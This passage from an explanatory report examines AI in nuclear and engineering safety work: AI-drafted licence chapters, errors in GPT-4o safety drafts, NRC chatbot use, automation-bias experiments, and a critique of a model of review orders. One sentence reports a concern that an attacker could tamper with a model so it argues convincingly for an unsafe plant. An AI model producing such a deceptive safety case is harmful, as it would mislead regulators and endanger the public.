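| Day | 4 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 8 |

If the night shift works as well as the day shift but gets harder jobs, the seals it installs may fail twice as often. A tool that compared the shifts would find this difference, and the plant might retrain the night shift, which wouldn't help. The tool can correct for the difficulty of each job if the records include it, but otherwise analyzing those records won't reveal the mistake.

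Problem reports can also increase when the equipment has not got worse. EPRI gives the example of a plant outage, when staff report many more problems with systems inside the reactor containment. A tool without data on the outage might treat the increase as a sign of deterioration.

### The habits in past cause codes

When investigators close a report, they often choose a cause from a standard list, and a model can be trained to predict their choices. But like a model trained on past concessions, it learns what people decided, whether or not they were right.

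In a hypothetical set of 100 valve failures, investigators coded 70 as technician errors and 30 as worn parts. In 40 of the 70, the technician had followed an unclear procedure, but the investigator stopped asking questions after identifying who had made the mistake. A model that reproduced every code would score 100% against the records but be right about only 60 of the failures. The plant would keep retraining technicians instead of fixing the unclear procedure.

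Some evidence suggests that codes in plant records are unreliable. Plants label reports with trend codes, categories that let staff count similar problems, and EPRI estimates that people can get these wrong 25% of the time or more. EPRI recommends automating trend codes first because a mistake in one has little immediate effect. Utility G has automated all of its trend coding since 2019. An early version of its system attached the five most likely codes to a report, so the number of reports under a code depended partly on a software setting. An investigator who later searches for similar failures could mistake an effect of the software for a real trend.

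Retraining a model on codes that software assigned can reinforce the software's mistakes, so EPRI advises developers to exclude records coded by software from training and have people continue to code a sample.

Patterns are more useful for showing that an earlier explanation was wrong. If a plant has blamed a valve failure on technicians and retrained them three times, and the valve fails again, the plant probably got either the cause or the correction wrong. Criterion XVI requires plants to prevent significant problems from recurring, so a tool that finds such repeats among thousands of reports would be useful even if it never proposed a cause.

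### What an investigator still has to do

A language model can propose a cause that is convincing but wrong. To measure how often this happens, testers would need many completed investigations in which physical evidence had confirmed the cause. The cases would have to be absent from the model's training data and include enough unusual causes to report its score on those separately. Testers would give the model only the records available on the day of the failure and let it request further measurements. They should also give the same cases to experienced investigators for comparison, since investigators would get some wrong too.

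Even a model that did well on such a test would need someone to collect the evidence. In the example of the leaking pump seal, a misaligned shaft, a faulty seal or an installation mistake might be the cause, and all three could lead to the same condition report. The investigator has to measure the alignment before a mechanic takes the pump apart, because dismantling it destroys that evidence. She also has to keep the old seal, examine how it wore, and ask the mechanic which version of the procedure he used and whether he could follow it. A language model could help by listing the possible causes and the evidence each would leave, such as uneven wear from a misaligned shaft. It could also remind her to measure the alignment in time.

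She then has to rule out the other explanations. If the shaft is misaligned, she should check whether similar pumps with the same misalignment leak more often than well-aligned ones. If both leak equally often, the misalignment is probably not causing the leak, no matter how many past reports listed it as the cause.

Finally, someone has to check whether the correction worked. If the seal used to fail about once every two years, it has about a 61% chance of surviving the next year even if the correction did nothing. The plant can learn more quickly by measuring something that should change immediately, such as the pump's vibration after a mechanic has realigned the shaft.

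## A reactor licence application drafted by AI

Before a nuclear plant is built, engineers have to work out how it could fail. Their safety analysis describes the plant, identifies possible accidents and explains how the design prevents or limits them. The applicant's engineers are accountable for the analysis, and the regulator's engineers decide whether it justifies a licence. Reactor developers have begun to use language models to draft parts of these analyses.

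A reactor in the United States can face two such reviews. The Department of Energy (DOE) can authorise a demonstration reactor, but a commercial one normally needs a licence from the NRC, which expects the analysis in a different form. A developer that has satisfied DOE may therefore have to rewrite much of its analysis for the NRC.

### One chapter in one day

The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool had done such a rewrite in one day, a task it says typically takes a team four to six weeks. The company Everstar developed the tool, Gordian, on Microsoft's cloud platform, and INL and Argonne National Laboratory took part in the demonstration.

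The main input was a preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, a hypothetical design from INL's National Reactor Innovation Center. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that Gordian also had safety analyses of the Idaho site and of a reactor test facility, along with the NRC's document archive and federal regulations. The 208-page output corresponded to chapter 5 of a licence application. *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, from the government technology publication FedScoop, overstates the achievement by calling the output "a 208-page license application".

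Gordian searches the source documents and drafts text that cites them. Experts first wrote "skill modules", instructions on what each section must contain and how DOE's material corresponds to the NRC's requirements. The modules also require the tool to use only what it can cite and to check its own work.

Most of the task was conversion, since experts had already written the safety analyses. DOE also says that Gordian has physics and engineering tools, so that its output is "computed and verified, not inferred", but DOE does not identify any new calculation in the chapter. A reviewer would need to know about any number that the tool calculated, because it may not have been checked by anyone, unlike a number copied from an engineer's work in the source.

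DOE reports that the tool identified missing or incomplete information that an NRC application would need. Neither DOE nor Nuclear News lists the gaps, so it is unclear how many there were or whether the tool missed any. Checking for missing information is easier here than it was for the Boeing door plug, because the NRC's requirements list what an application should contain. A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the draft was incomplete because the preliminary analysis was incomplete, and that this was "not a failure of the tool".

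An expert then checked the draft for accuracy, gaps, consistency and grammar. According to the spokesperson, the expert found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that engineers expect to revise. The two accounts do not include the time the expert spent, the number of errors, or a comparison with a chapter that people had written from the same sources.

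The spokesperson did say that Gordian needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Confusing the two is a serious error. For example, a reactor might normally run with its coolant at 700 to 750°C and have a safety limit of 850°C. A pump fault that raises the temperature by 60°C would then take the coolant to at most 810°C, which is within the limit. But if the draft gives 850°C as the top of the operating range, operators could believe they may run the reactor at that temperature, and the same fault would take the coolant to 910°C. Checking the numbers alone would not catch the mistake, because both would match the source documents.

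### Errors in an earlier test at Idaho

INL has published a much more detailed evaluation of a different tool. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a pre-release Microsoft program with the language model GPT-4o to draft the first chapter of a safety analysis. The chapter describes a test facility for small reactors, with a generic gas reactor inside it. Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the chapter, and the research team compared one of its sections with versions written by newer models.

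| Problem in the GPT-4o drafts | Why it was wrong | What a reviewer needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate limit of 10,500 cubic centimetres per second | The design document gives 5,500, and no source supports the higher figure | The design document |
| Reactor power of 600 megawatts | The facility can host reactors of up to 20 megawatts | Knowledge of the facility |
| Boric acid control and emergency core cooling | The design does not rely on these features, which belong to other types of reactor | Knowledge of the reactor type |
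| Critical information about the facility left out | The chapter should contain it | Knowledge of what the chapter must cover |

The chapter also had some faults that were easy to spot: leftover instructions, first-person sentences and fragments of conversation between the AI agents that wrote it.

The settings also affected what the program wrote. It uses a source passage only if its relevance score is above a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 20%, the draft included plausible features, such as decontamination facilities, that were not clearly tied to the source documents. At 100%, the draft omitted details such as the wind and snow loads. A reviewer who sees only the finished text cannot tell which setting produced it.

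GPT-4o was already old when INL tested it, and newer models did better. Given the same prompt, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both reported the correct leak rate. GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, but Claude described it in detail. The team gave Claude five out of five on every measure.

Even so, the quoted passage from Claude's draft appears to contradict itself, which the report does not discuss. It describes "2-out-of-4" voting, in which any two of four channels can trigger a shutdown, but lists only three channels. The mismatch may come from the source documents, since the design was unfinished, or the fourth channel may be somewhere else. An engineer who had to draw the system would need to find out which.

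The analysts estimated that the GPT-4o draft could save about half the time needed to write the analysis by hand. They know the work well, so their estimate is worth taking seriously, but the report does not measure how long it takes to turn the draft into an acceptable chapter.

### Why one day does not measure the saving

DOE compares the four to six weeks a team takes to write the document with the one day the tool takes to generate it. A fair comparison would also include the time needed to prepare the sources and instructions, and to check and correct the draft.

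Suppose four people would need five weeks to write the chapter, or 800 hours of work. With the tool, experts spend 100 hours on preparation, one hour checking each of the 208 pages, and 150 hours on corrections:

100 + 208 + 150 = 458 hours.

This saves 43%. But if a careful check takes two and a half hours per page, because the reviewer opens the cited sources and looks for omissions, the total rises to 770 hours and the saving falls to about 4%. (These figures are invented.) The company could reuse the instructions for its next application, so later savings might be larger. It could also save time by checking less carefully, and a drafting time of one day would not show which it had done.

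The effect on the schedule is smaller still. Dave (2026), in the Argonne presentation *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, puts the licensing of NuScale's small reactor at seven years and $500 million. Five weeks is about 1.4% of seven years. If several teams write the chapters at the same time, saving five weeks on every chapter brings the application forward by only about five weeks.

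AI tools might save more time by finding gaps in an application before the company submits it than by drafting it quickly. Dave's analysis of more than 1,200 documents on advanced reactors found that 95% of the exchanges between the NRC and applicants involved no issue that blocked progress, so much of the delay may come from routine requests for information. Finding the gaps early could prevent some of these requests, while a fast draft with wrong numbers could add to them.

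### The case for AI drafting

Developers and laboratory staff point first to the size of the task. An earlier INL report with the same title, *Evaluation of AI-enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, refers to recent licensing efforts that required hundreds of thousands of staff hours. Much of that work is moving information between documents and keeping it consistent, which is tedious and prone to human error. DOE's spokesperson argued that Gordian can find inconsistencies that several rounds of human review might miss.

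Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at INL, told Cowboy State Daily that drafting documents faster leaves his team more time to develop and test safety measures. He estimated that AI can get an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but said the expert must examine the result and is responsible for it. The time saved is the best argument for the tools, provided that employers let engineers spend it on safety. Employers could instead give them more documents to check.

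Everstar wants to compress the work of licensing, designing, manufacturing and operating nuclear plants by a factor of ten. One chapter for a hypothetical reactor is very limited evidence that it can.

### The objection: documents are a means to understanding

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf set out the main objection in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). The institute studies the social effects of AI and the companies that build it. Both women support nuclear energy, according to the institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*. Guerra says there that nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe", partly through the time that people spend on licensing.

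They argue that companies which sell AI drafting have misunderstood what licensing is for. Its purpose is to ensure that "those responsible for the risks should understand and control them", and producing documents is a means to that end. During the analysis, engineers ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. They also compare designs and choose between them, and the documents record what they learn. If a model produces the documents, a company could have them without its engineers having gained that understanding.

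Guerra and Khlaaf then argue that human review will not solve the problem. Language models make mistakes, and even a small mistake in a safety analysis can have serious consequences. Their text can also look compliant while containing subtle errors and omissions, which even experts may overlook because of automation bias. Reviewing the text carefully enough to counteract that bias would probably take longer than writing it. Guerra and Khlaaf also fear that relying on AI would weaken personal responsibility and the habit of learning from incidents, both of which they consider essential to nuclear safety.

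Guerra and Khlaaf cite a review by NASA researchers, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write suitable safety arguments. The researchers also warned that automation changes what people do in ways that "might set the human up to fail". Guerra and Khlaaf also worry that an attacker could tamper with a model so that it produces a convincing case for an unsafe plant, and that companies might have to share sensitive nuclear data with AI suppliers. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further and calls for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting.

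Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, but those models were older and the test measured recall, whereas Gordian works from documents. To support the claim that review takes longer than writing, they cite a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. That study used tools from early 2025, and programming is different work. INL's analysts expected the opposite for safety documents, though they only estimated it.

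### Reformatting and new analysis

The argument about understanding would apply even to a perfect draft, so it does not depend on how often models make mistakes. Its strength varies with what the tool does.

The concern that AI drafting erodes engineers' understanding is weakest when a tool only reformats. Engineers who have spent two years analysing a reactor for DOE understand it, and they will not lose that understanding when software rearranges their work under the NRC's headings. Microsoft and INL describe their tool as one that only reformats. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it constructs documents for people to check and does not perform analyses.

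However, conversion also requires some engineering judgement. Gordian's difficulty with safety limits and operating ranges arose during a conversion. A person who has to decide whether a temperature belongs under safety limits or operating ranges may discover that the original analysis was ambiguous. A reviewer who sees the temperature already classified has less reason to question it.

The objection is much stronger when the bulk of the drafting is new analysis. Suppose an engineer has to explain how a reactor stays cool if its main pump fails. She writes that there are two backup pumps, tries to show that they are independent, and discovers that both get their power from the same switchboard. The company then changes the design. If a model had written "two independent backup pumps provide cooling", she might have compared the sentence with the equipment list, found two pumps and approved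 it.

The engineer could also use a model to generate questions about her analysis, such as where each pump gets its power. The objection therefore applies less to this use than to tools that write the analysis for her. Generating questions would save less drafting time but could improve the analysis.

DOE responds to such concerns with the principle that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Its spokesperson said the office wants AI to write first drafts so that experts can concentrate on refining and reviewing them. This answers the charge that nobody would be responsible, but not the claim that reviewing produces less understanding than writing. In INL's own test, the people who produced the draft were not nuclear safety specialists, which makes this concern more concrete. Sinha Roy and colleagues present this as an advantage, since specialists could then start from a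 finished draft. Guerra and Khlaaf would see it as an example of the separation between writing and understanding that worries them.

Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a University of Wyoming chemist who uses AI in nuclear work, agrees with part of the objection. She told Cowboy State Daily that she would not want students to use AI while they are learning, because she wants them to "learn what the process looks like". Experienced analysts can review a draft because they have written many, so a company that automates the writing will have to train its next reviewers some other way.

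### How the regulator uses AI

NRC staff have had their own chatbot, SimplifAI, since August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that it runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions from NRC documents. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes special versions for reviewing requests to run an existing reactor at higher power. These give project managers and technical reviewers selected documents and prepared prompts, with the aim of "supporting, not replacing, professional judgment". The NRC has also been testing ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for work such as drafting and summarising non-sensitive information.

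In *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, Graham (2026) attributes the title's claim to Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer. The claim may be true, but the NRC has other reasons to work faster, including a May 2025 presidential order to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

The NRC's statements on independent judgement are clear but general. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, said at a workshop in September 2026 that the agency must not compromise "the quality or independence of our regulatory decisions". According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, she wants staff to know how to validate and challenge an AI result, and when human judgement must prevail. She said the NRC needs to understand what an applicant's AI does, what evidence it supports and how it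 could fail.

Challenging a result takes expertise, which the NRC is losing. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, as FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports. Many of those who left were senior specialists. The White House has proposed cutting another 196 posts, or 7%. That implies a workforce of about 2,800, so the net loss of 451 people equals about a sixth of it. Meanwhile the NRC expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The report calls on the NRC to assess its staffing needs better.

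Carusone hopes that AI will let newer employees draw on "decades of institutional knowledge". A chatbot can quickly find an old safety evaluation, but not what a retired reviewer knew and never wrote down, such as which kinds of calculation had turned out to be unreliable. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could also erode the skills of regulators themselves. If that happened, the agency would depend more on its tools as its staff became less able to check them.

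### When both sides use language models

A licence review is meant to let a second group of engineers find what the first group missed. If both groups use similar AI models, they may miss the same problems, as two analysts of steam generator data can.

In licensing, the applicant can run a checking tool before the NRC does. DOE plans a "reviewing agent" that will compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance. In a hypothetical case, a draft contains 100 errors, and the applicant's checker finds 80, which the engineers correct. If the NRC then uses the same checker, it will probably find few of the remaining 20, because the checker has already missed them. A different checker that also finds 80% of errors, but whose misses are independent of the first one's, would find about 16. The NRC should therefore test its tools on errors that applicants' tools tend to miss, not only on documents that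 nobody has checked with AI.

The two tools may also rely on the same source documents. If the applicant's draft gives the wrong leak rate, the NRC's tool can find the mistake by comparing the draft with the design document. But if an engineer made a mistake in the calculation behind the design document, the two documents will match, and both tools may report no inconsistency. To find that mistake, the NRC needs evidence independent of the applicant's text, such as its own calculation. Harter spent four years building reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate TerraPower's Natrium reactor, and models like these can reveal such a mistake.

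A new rule makes independent evidence more important. In October 2026 the NRC decided to let commercial applicants reuse analyses and test data from DOE and military reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the agency as saying that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review". Reusing good test data is sensible, since repeating an expensive experiment may add little. But an error in a DOE analysis could now pass through an AI conversion into a commercial application, and then through an AI summary to the NRC reviewer, even if each document accurately reflected the one before it.

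AI also makes an applicant's written answers weaker evidence that its engineers understand the design. When an NRC reviewer asks why two backup pumps are independent, a good written answer has usually meant that someone at the company understood the question. A language model can now write a good answer for an engineer who does not. The NRC could ask the responsible engineers to explain the design in person, without the tool, and to work through a fault that the application does not describe. An engineer who knows that both pumps depend on one switchboard will be able to say what happens when it fails.

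## Do engineers catch what the machine gets wrong? Experiments and a model

An expert who reviews an AI-drafted safety chapter has to find the mistakes in text that is mostly right. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them machine output with known errors. Most participants were doctors, students or volunteers rather than engineers, so applying the results to a concession or a licence application takes some care.

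### Doctors with faulty advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of automation bias among doctors in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

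*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but the faulty advice contained errors in only three. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the doctors lost about 28 points on them. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

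No group worked without AI, so the trial measures the harm of wrong advice compared with right advice and does not establish that the doctors would have done better on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Correct AI advice greatly improved their accuracy, and wrong advice lowered it to significantly below the unaided level.

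An AI tool that is usually right may mislead people more when it fails than one that is often wrong, because they have learned to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists that deliberately built up this trust. The first 10 mammograms came with correct ratings, supposedly from a new AI product, and 12 of the next 40 came with wrong ones. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but if senior engineers behaved like these radiologists, a company that relied on them to catch a tool's mistakes would be taking a large risk.

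### Where AI help improved the result

The best evidence for AI assistance in checking files comes from a court. If a person who is sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can enter a default judgment for the company claiming the debt, but only if the file meets certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted such a judgment. In 4% of them, the file had major defects, such as missing evidence, that should have prevented the judgment. The court's attorneys spent about four minutes on each file, which averaged about 55 pages.

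The researchers built an assistant that checks a file against seven requirements and highlights the passages in the original documents that each recommendation is based on. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest when students had to search many documents, with up to 62% fewer errors. The students had more time than court staff do, so those working without the assistant were not rushed.

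This is close to what a technician does when she checks whether an aircraft's file is complete, because in both cases the evidence is scattered through a long file and the reviewer knows what the file should contain. But missing evidence left a visible gap in the study because judges, court attorneys and legal academics had written the list of requirements before anyone used the tool. The study is therefore much weaker evidence about unplanned work, such as the opening of Boeing's door plug.

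Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested factory workers on a copy of their real job. At a Siemens plant in Switzerland in 2021, workers judged images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, spending about ten seconds on each. All of them saw an AI quality score. One group also saw a heatmap that highlighted possible defects, and it performed 7.7 percentage points better than the group that saw only the score. Radiologists looking for lung lesions gained 4.7 points from heatmaps in a similar experiment.

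This experiment also had no group without AI, so it compares two ways of presenting the same machine judgement. The heatmap probably helped because workers could look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component was really missing. It would help less with defects the program had scored as normal, about two of the 28, since there would be little to highlight.

The court assistant and the heatmap both directed people to evidence they could check. Worledge and colleagues designed theirs this way because of earlier studies. These had found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations that help users verify the answer can reduce that reliance. For a concession tool, a link to the old stress calculation would therefore be more useful than a paragraph on why the repair is acceptable.

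### How far the results apply to engineers

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to expect less automation bias from engineers doing their own jobs. Among the studies it covers, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found none tested experts on such tasks. An engineer who signs for a wing fitting has far more reason to be careful than someone paid by the task. The doctors in Pakistan also had less at stake than that engineer, because their patients were fictitious.

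*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, also found little sign of wholesale copying. A chatbot prepared consultations for specialists, and the researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who did not. The trial did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors would have caught.

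Other differences make the engineer's position worse. In most of these experiments, participants could see the wrong answer and compare it with the case. An engineer may instead have to notice a hazard or a record that nobody has mentioned. She may also wait years to learn whether a decision was right, or never find out.

Engineers may also stop looking at the evidence. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot cell that inspects kitchen hoods at a factory. It cut the time for each check from 82 to 61 seconds, and eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the part 82% less often. This reduced their visual workload, as the researchers note. But the system's surface-defect detection was only about 85% accurate, and an operator who seldom looks at a hood is unlikely to see a scratch that the camera has missed. Most of the system's errors were false alarms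 on white hoods, so misses may be rare. Comparing the number of defects that got past the cell with the number that got past operators before would show whether inspection became less reliable.

There is little research on inspectors themselves. Bertovic (2018), in *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT*, wrote that human factors had received the least attention in studies of the reliability of non-destructive testing (inspection by ultrasound, eddy currents and similar methods). She described the risks in automated testing as unknown. *Human-in-the-Loop*, a more recent paper from Germany's federal institute for materials research, recommends training inspectors in probability and in reflecting on their own judgements, but bases this on psychological theory. A workshop report from BINDT (2026), the British institute for such testing, covers what regulators, insurers and courts would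 require before accepting automated decisions. A company that wants to know how often its engineers catch a tool's mistakes will probably have to measure this itself.

### Language models in hazard analysis and safety cases

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could cause harm. In HAZOP, one common method, they take each part of a process and consider what would happen if, say, there were too much flow or none. In STPA, another, they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that cause harm if they are given, not given, or given at the wrong time or for the wrong duration.

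*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites several early tests of language models on these tasks, with mixed results. In 2023 Diemert and Weber found that 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. In a 2024 test, about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 identified needed correction by an expert. In 2025 Qi and colleagues found that only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios that four models produced were valid. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

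The weaknesses in how researchers run such tests have lasted longer. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. In 38 of them the main technique was writing better prompts, and another 26 discussed ideas without fully implementing them. Recurring problems included missed rare hazards, duplicates and vague entries. Many studies used well-known public examples that the models may have seen in training, so a good score could reflect memory. The expert's role was also not always clear.

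One way to prevent omissions is to have software lay out the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This should keep the model from omitting a case such as a valve closing too late. But the language model also draws up the list of controllers, so if it leaves out the maintenance technician, the tool creates no slots for the technician's mistakes. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so an engineer could have a lot to check.

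In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) generate accident scenarios from NASA's collection of aviation incident reports. Each scenario comes with the most similar past reports, for an analyst to compare, and a plausibility score based on how many combinations of its causes have occurred before with the same outcome. For example, if icing and a failed navigation computer have each led to an emergency landing, but never together, a scenario in which they jointly cause one scores 1 out of a possible 2. A cause that had never led to an emergency landing would score 0 on its own, even if it were a real danger. The score is useful for finding new combinations of familiar causes, as the researchers intend, but analysts should not use it to dismiss unfamiliar causes.

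Language models can also review a finished assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The one for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A reviewer who has to find the argument in so much text may end up checking mainly its presentation. In *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed several assurance cases. Most of the reviews were fairly good, but some contained invented claims or comments too general to act on, and the researchers concluded that people still had to refine them. The scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, not the share of known flaws they found.

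Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured that share in psychology. He planted 100 errors in ten papers and ran them through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. He did not count false alarms, and results from psychology papers may not carry over to safety cases. Still, the result suggests that a company could catch many more mistakes by using several different models, but should not expect them to notice everything that is missing.

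### Siddique's four orders of work

Siddique argues that the same AI tool can improve or degrade a safety analysis, depending on when the engineer sees its output. He compares four ways of ordering the work by the share of real safety issues that the final analysis would contain. In his example, an engineer alone finds 85% of these issues and the AI alone finds 65%.

| Order of work | What happens | Share of issues found |
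|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI drafts the analysis, and engineers read the draft before they review and extend it | 68% |
| Separate analyses | Engineers and the AI work without seeing each other's results, and a lead engineer combines them | 88% |
| AI for clerical tasks only | Engineers do all the safety reasoning; the AI formats documents, fills in templates and cross-references standards | 84% |
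| Engineer first | The engineer completes an analysis, then asks the AI for gaps and decides which suggestions to accept | 90% |

For the AI-first order, the formula is

q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × [1 − (1 − a·g·q_h)^k].

Here q_AI is the share of issues the AI finds, q_h is the share one engineer would find alone, and *k* is the number of engineers who review the draft. The factor *a* is how much of an engineer's ability to find other issues remains after they read the draft, and *g* is the share of the normal time the engineer still has.

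Siddique calculates *a* as 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. He assumes that the draft narrows the engineer's thinking to 80% of the possible failures, that she spends 30% of her effort looking beyond the draft, and that she keeps only 70% of what she finds there because she doubts herself when the AI has not mentioned it. He sets *g* at 0.6 to represent managers cutting a 40-hour analysis to 24 hours after seeing how quickly the AI produced a draft.

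The chance that one engineer finds an issue the AI missed is then 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 8.6%. The AI misses 35% of the issues, so the engineer adds 0.35 × 0.086, or 3 percentage points, to the AI's 65%. If the draft did not affect her thinking and she kept all her time, she would add almost 30 points, for a total of about 95%.

The formula for the engineer-first order starts from the engineer's own findings:

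q_h + (1 − q_h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × q_AI ≈ 90%.

One of the two 0.7s allows for the engineer's analysis narrowing the AI's search, and the other is the share of the AI's correct suggestions that she accepts. For clerical use, Siddique subtracts 1.5% of the engineer's 85%, in case the tasks given to the AI include some safety reasoning. For separate analyses, he subtracts 12 points for blind spots that the engineers and the AI share, and a small amount for issues that they all miss by chance.

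### Testing the model

None of these values come from measurements of safety engineers. Siddique calls them illustrative, says that his qualitative conclusions hold over a wide range of values, and says that measuring them is the essential next step. The experiments on doctors and radiologists make it plausible that a draft sways its reviewers, but they measured whether people accepted wrong answers, while *a* concerns whether people find missing ones.

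The comparison between orders is also uneven because the 88% for separate analyses is based on three engineers, while the 68% for AI first is based on one. Three engineers would find about 73% with AI first. One engineer would find about 84% with separate analyses, slightly less than the engineer alone.

That last result cannot be right, because the combined analysis contains everything the engineer found and so must cover at least 85% of the issues. Siddique deducts the 12 points for shared blind spots even though the 85% should already account for what the engineer cannot see. He makes no such deduction for the other orders. The AI also adds almost nothing to the 88%. If it found no issues at all, the formula would still give 87.8% for three engineers, compared with 87.9% with the AI.

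Time pressure matters even more. Siddique includes it only in his formula for the AI-first order, though he writes that it can also affect the engineer-first order and, usually less severely, the separate one. The following table applies his formulas to one engineer in each order, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | AI first | Separate analyses | Engineer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddique's values, with time cut only in the AI-first order | 68% | 84% | 90% |
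| Full time in every order | 70% | 84% | 90% |
| 40% less time in every order | 68% | 76% | 67% |
| AI alone finds 90% | 91% | 87% | 92% |
| AI alone finds 95% | 95% | 87% | 92% |

If managers cut the engineer's time by 40% in every review order, the engineer-first order loses its whole advantage. She would find only 51% of the issues herself, and the AI's suggestions would bring the total to 67%. This calculation assumes, as Siddique does, that findings fall in proportion to time. The real loss may be smaller, since engineers probably find the obvious issues early. Even so, having engineers review first will not help much if they lack the time to do it properly.

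Siddique also ignores false alarms. In the 2025 HAZOP test, at most 37% of the scenarios were valid. At that rate, a list with 65 valid entries would include about 111 invalid ones, and an engineer who needed ten minutes to reject each would spend over 18 hours on them. The AI-first formula also assumes that she keeps every valid entry. If she wrongly rejected 10% of them, the 68% would fall to about 61%. Some of the analysts who settled disagreements about steam generator tubes made this kind of mistake, rejecting correct reports of cracks.

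A stronger AI would change the results considerably. Siddique states that AI-first review matches the engineer working alone once the AI finds 74% of the issues by itself, but his own formula and values give a break-even of about 84%. At 74%, AI-first review would find only 76% of the issues, compared with the engineer's 85%. The 74% threshold would be correct if the draft and the time pressure together left the engineer with half of her ability instead of a tenth.

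Above about 91%, AI first does better than engineer first in these formulas. Current models are much better than those in the early hazard-analysis tests, so some may already be that good on some systems, but this is hard to confirm. As Siddique points out, nobody can verify before a system enters service that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm, so nobody can calculate what share of them the AI found. A company could test the AI on older systems with long accident records, but its score might be lower on a new design.

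Two of his conclusions still hold after these corrections. First, if engineers rarely find anything missing from the AI's draft, the final analysis can be only slightly better than the draft, however many engineers sign it. Second, an engineer who completes her own analysis first, with enough time, keeps what she would have found without the AI, so the AI can only add to it. The ranking of the other orders and the small difference between 88% and 90% depend too much on the assumptions to guide a choice.

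### Remedies for over-reliance

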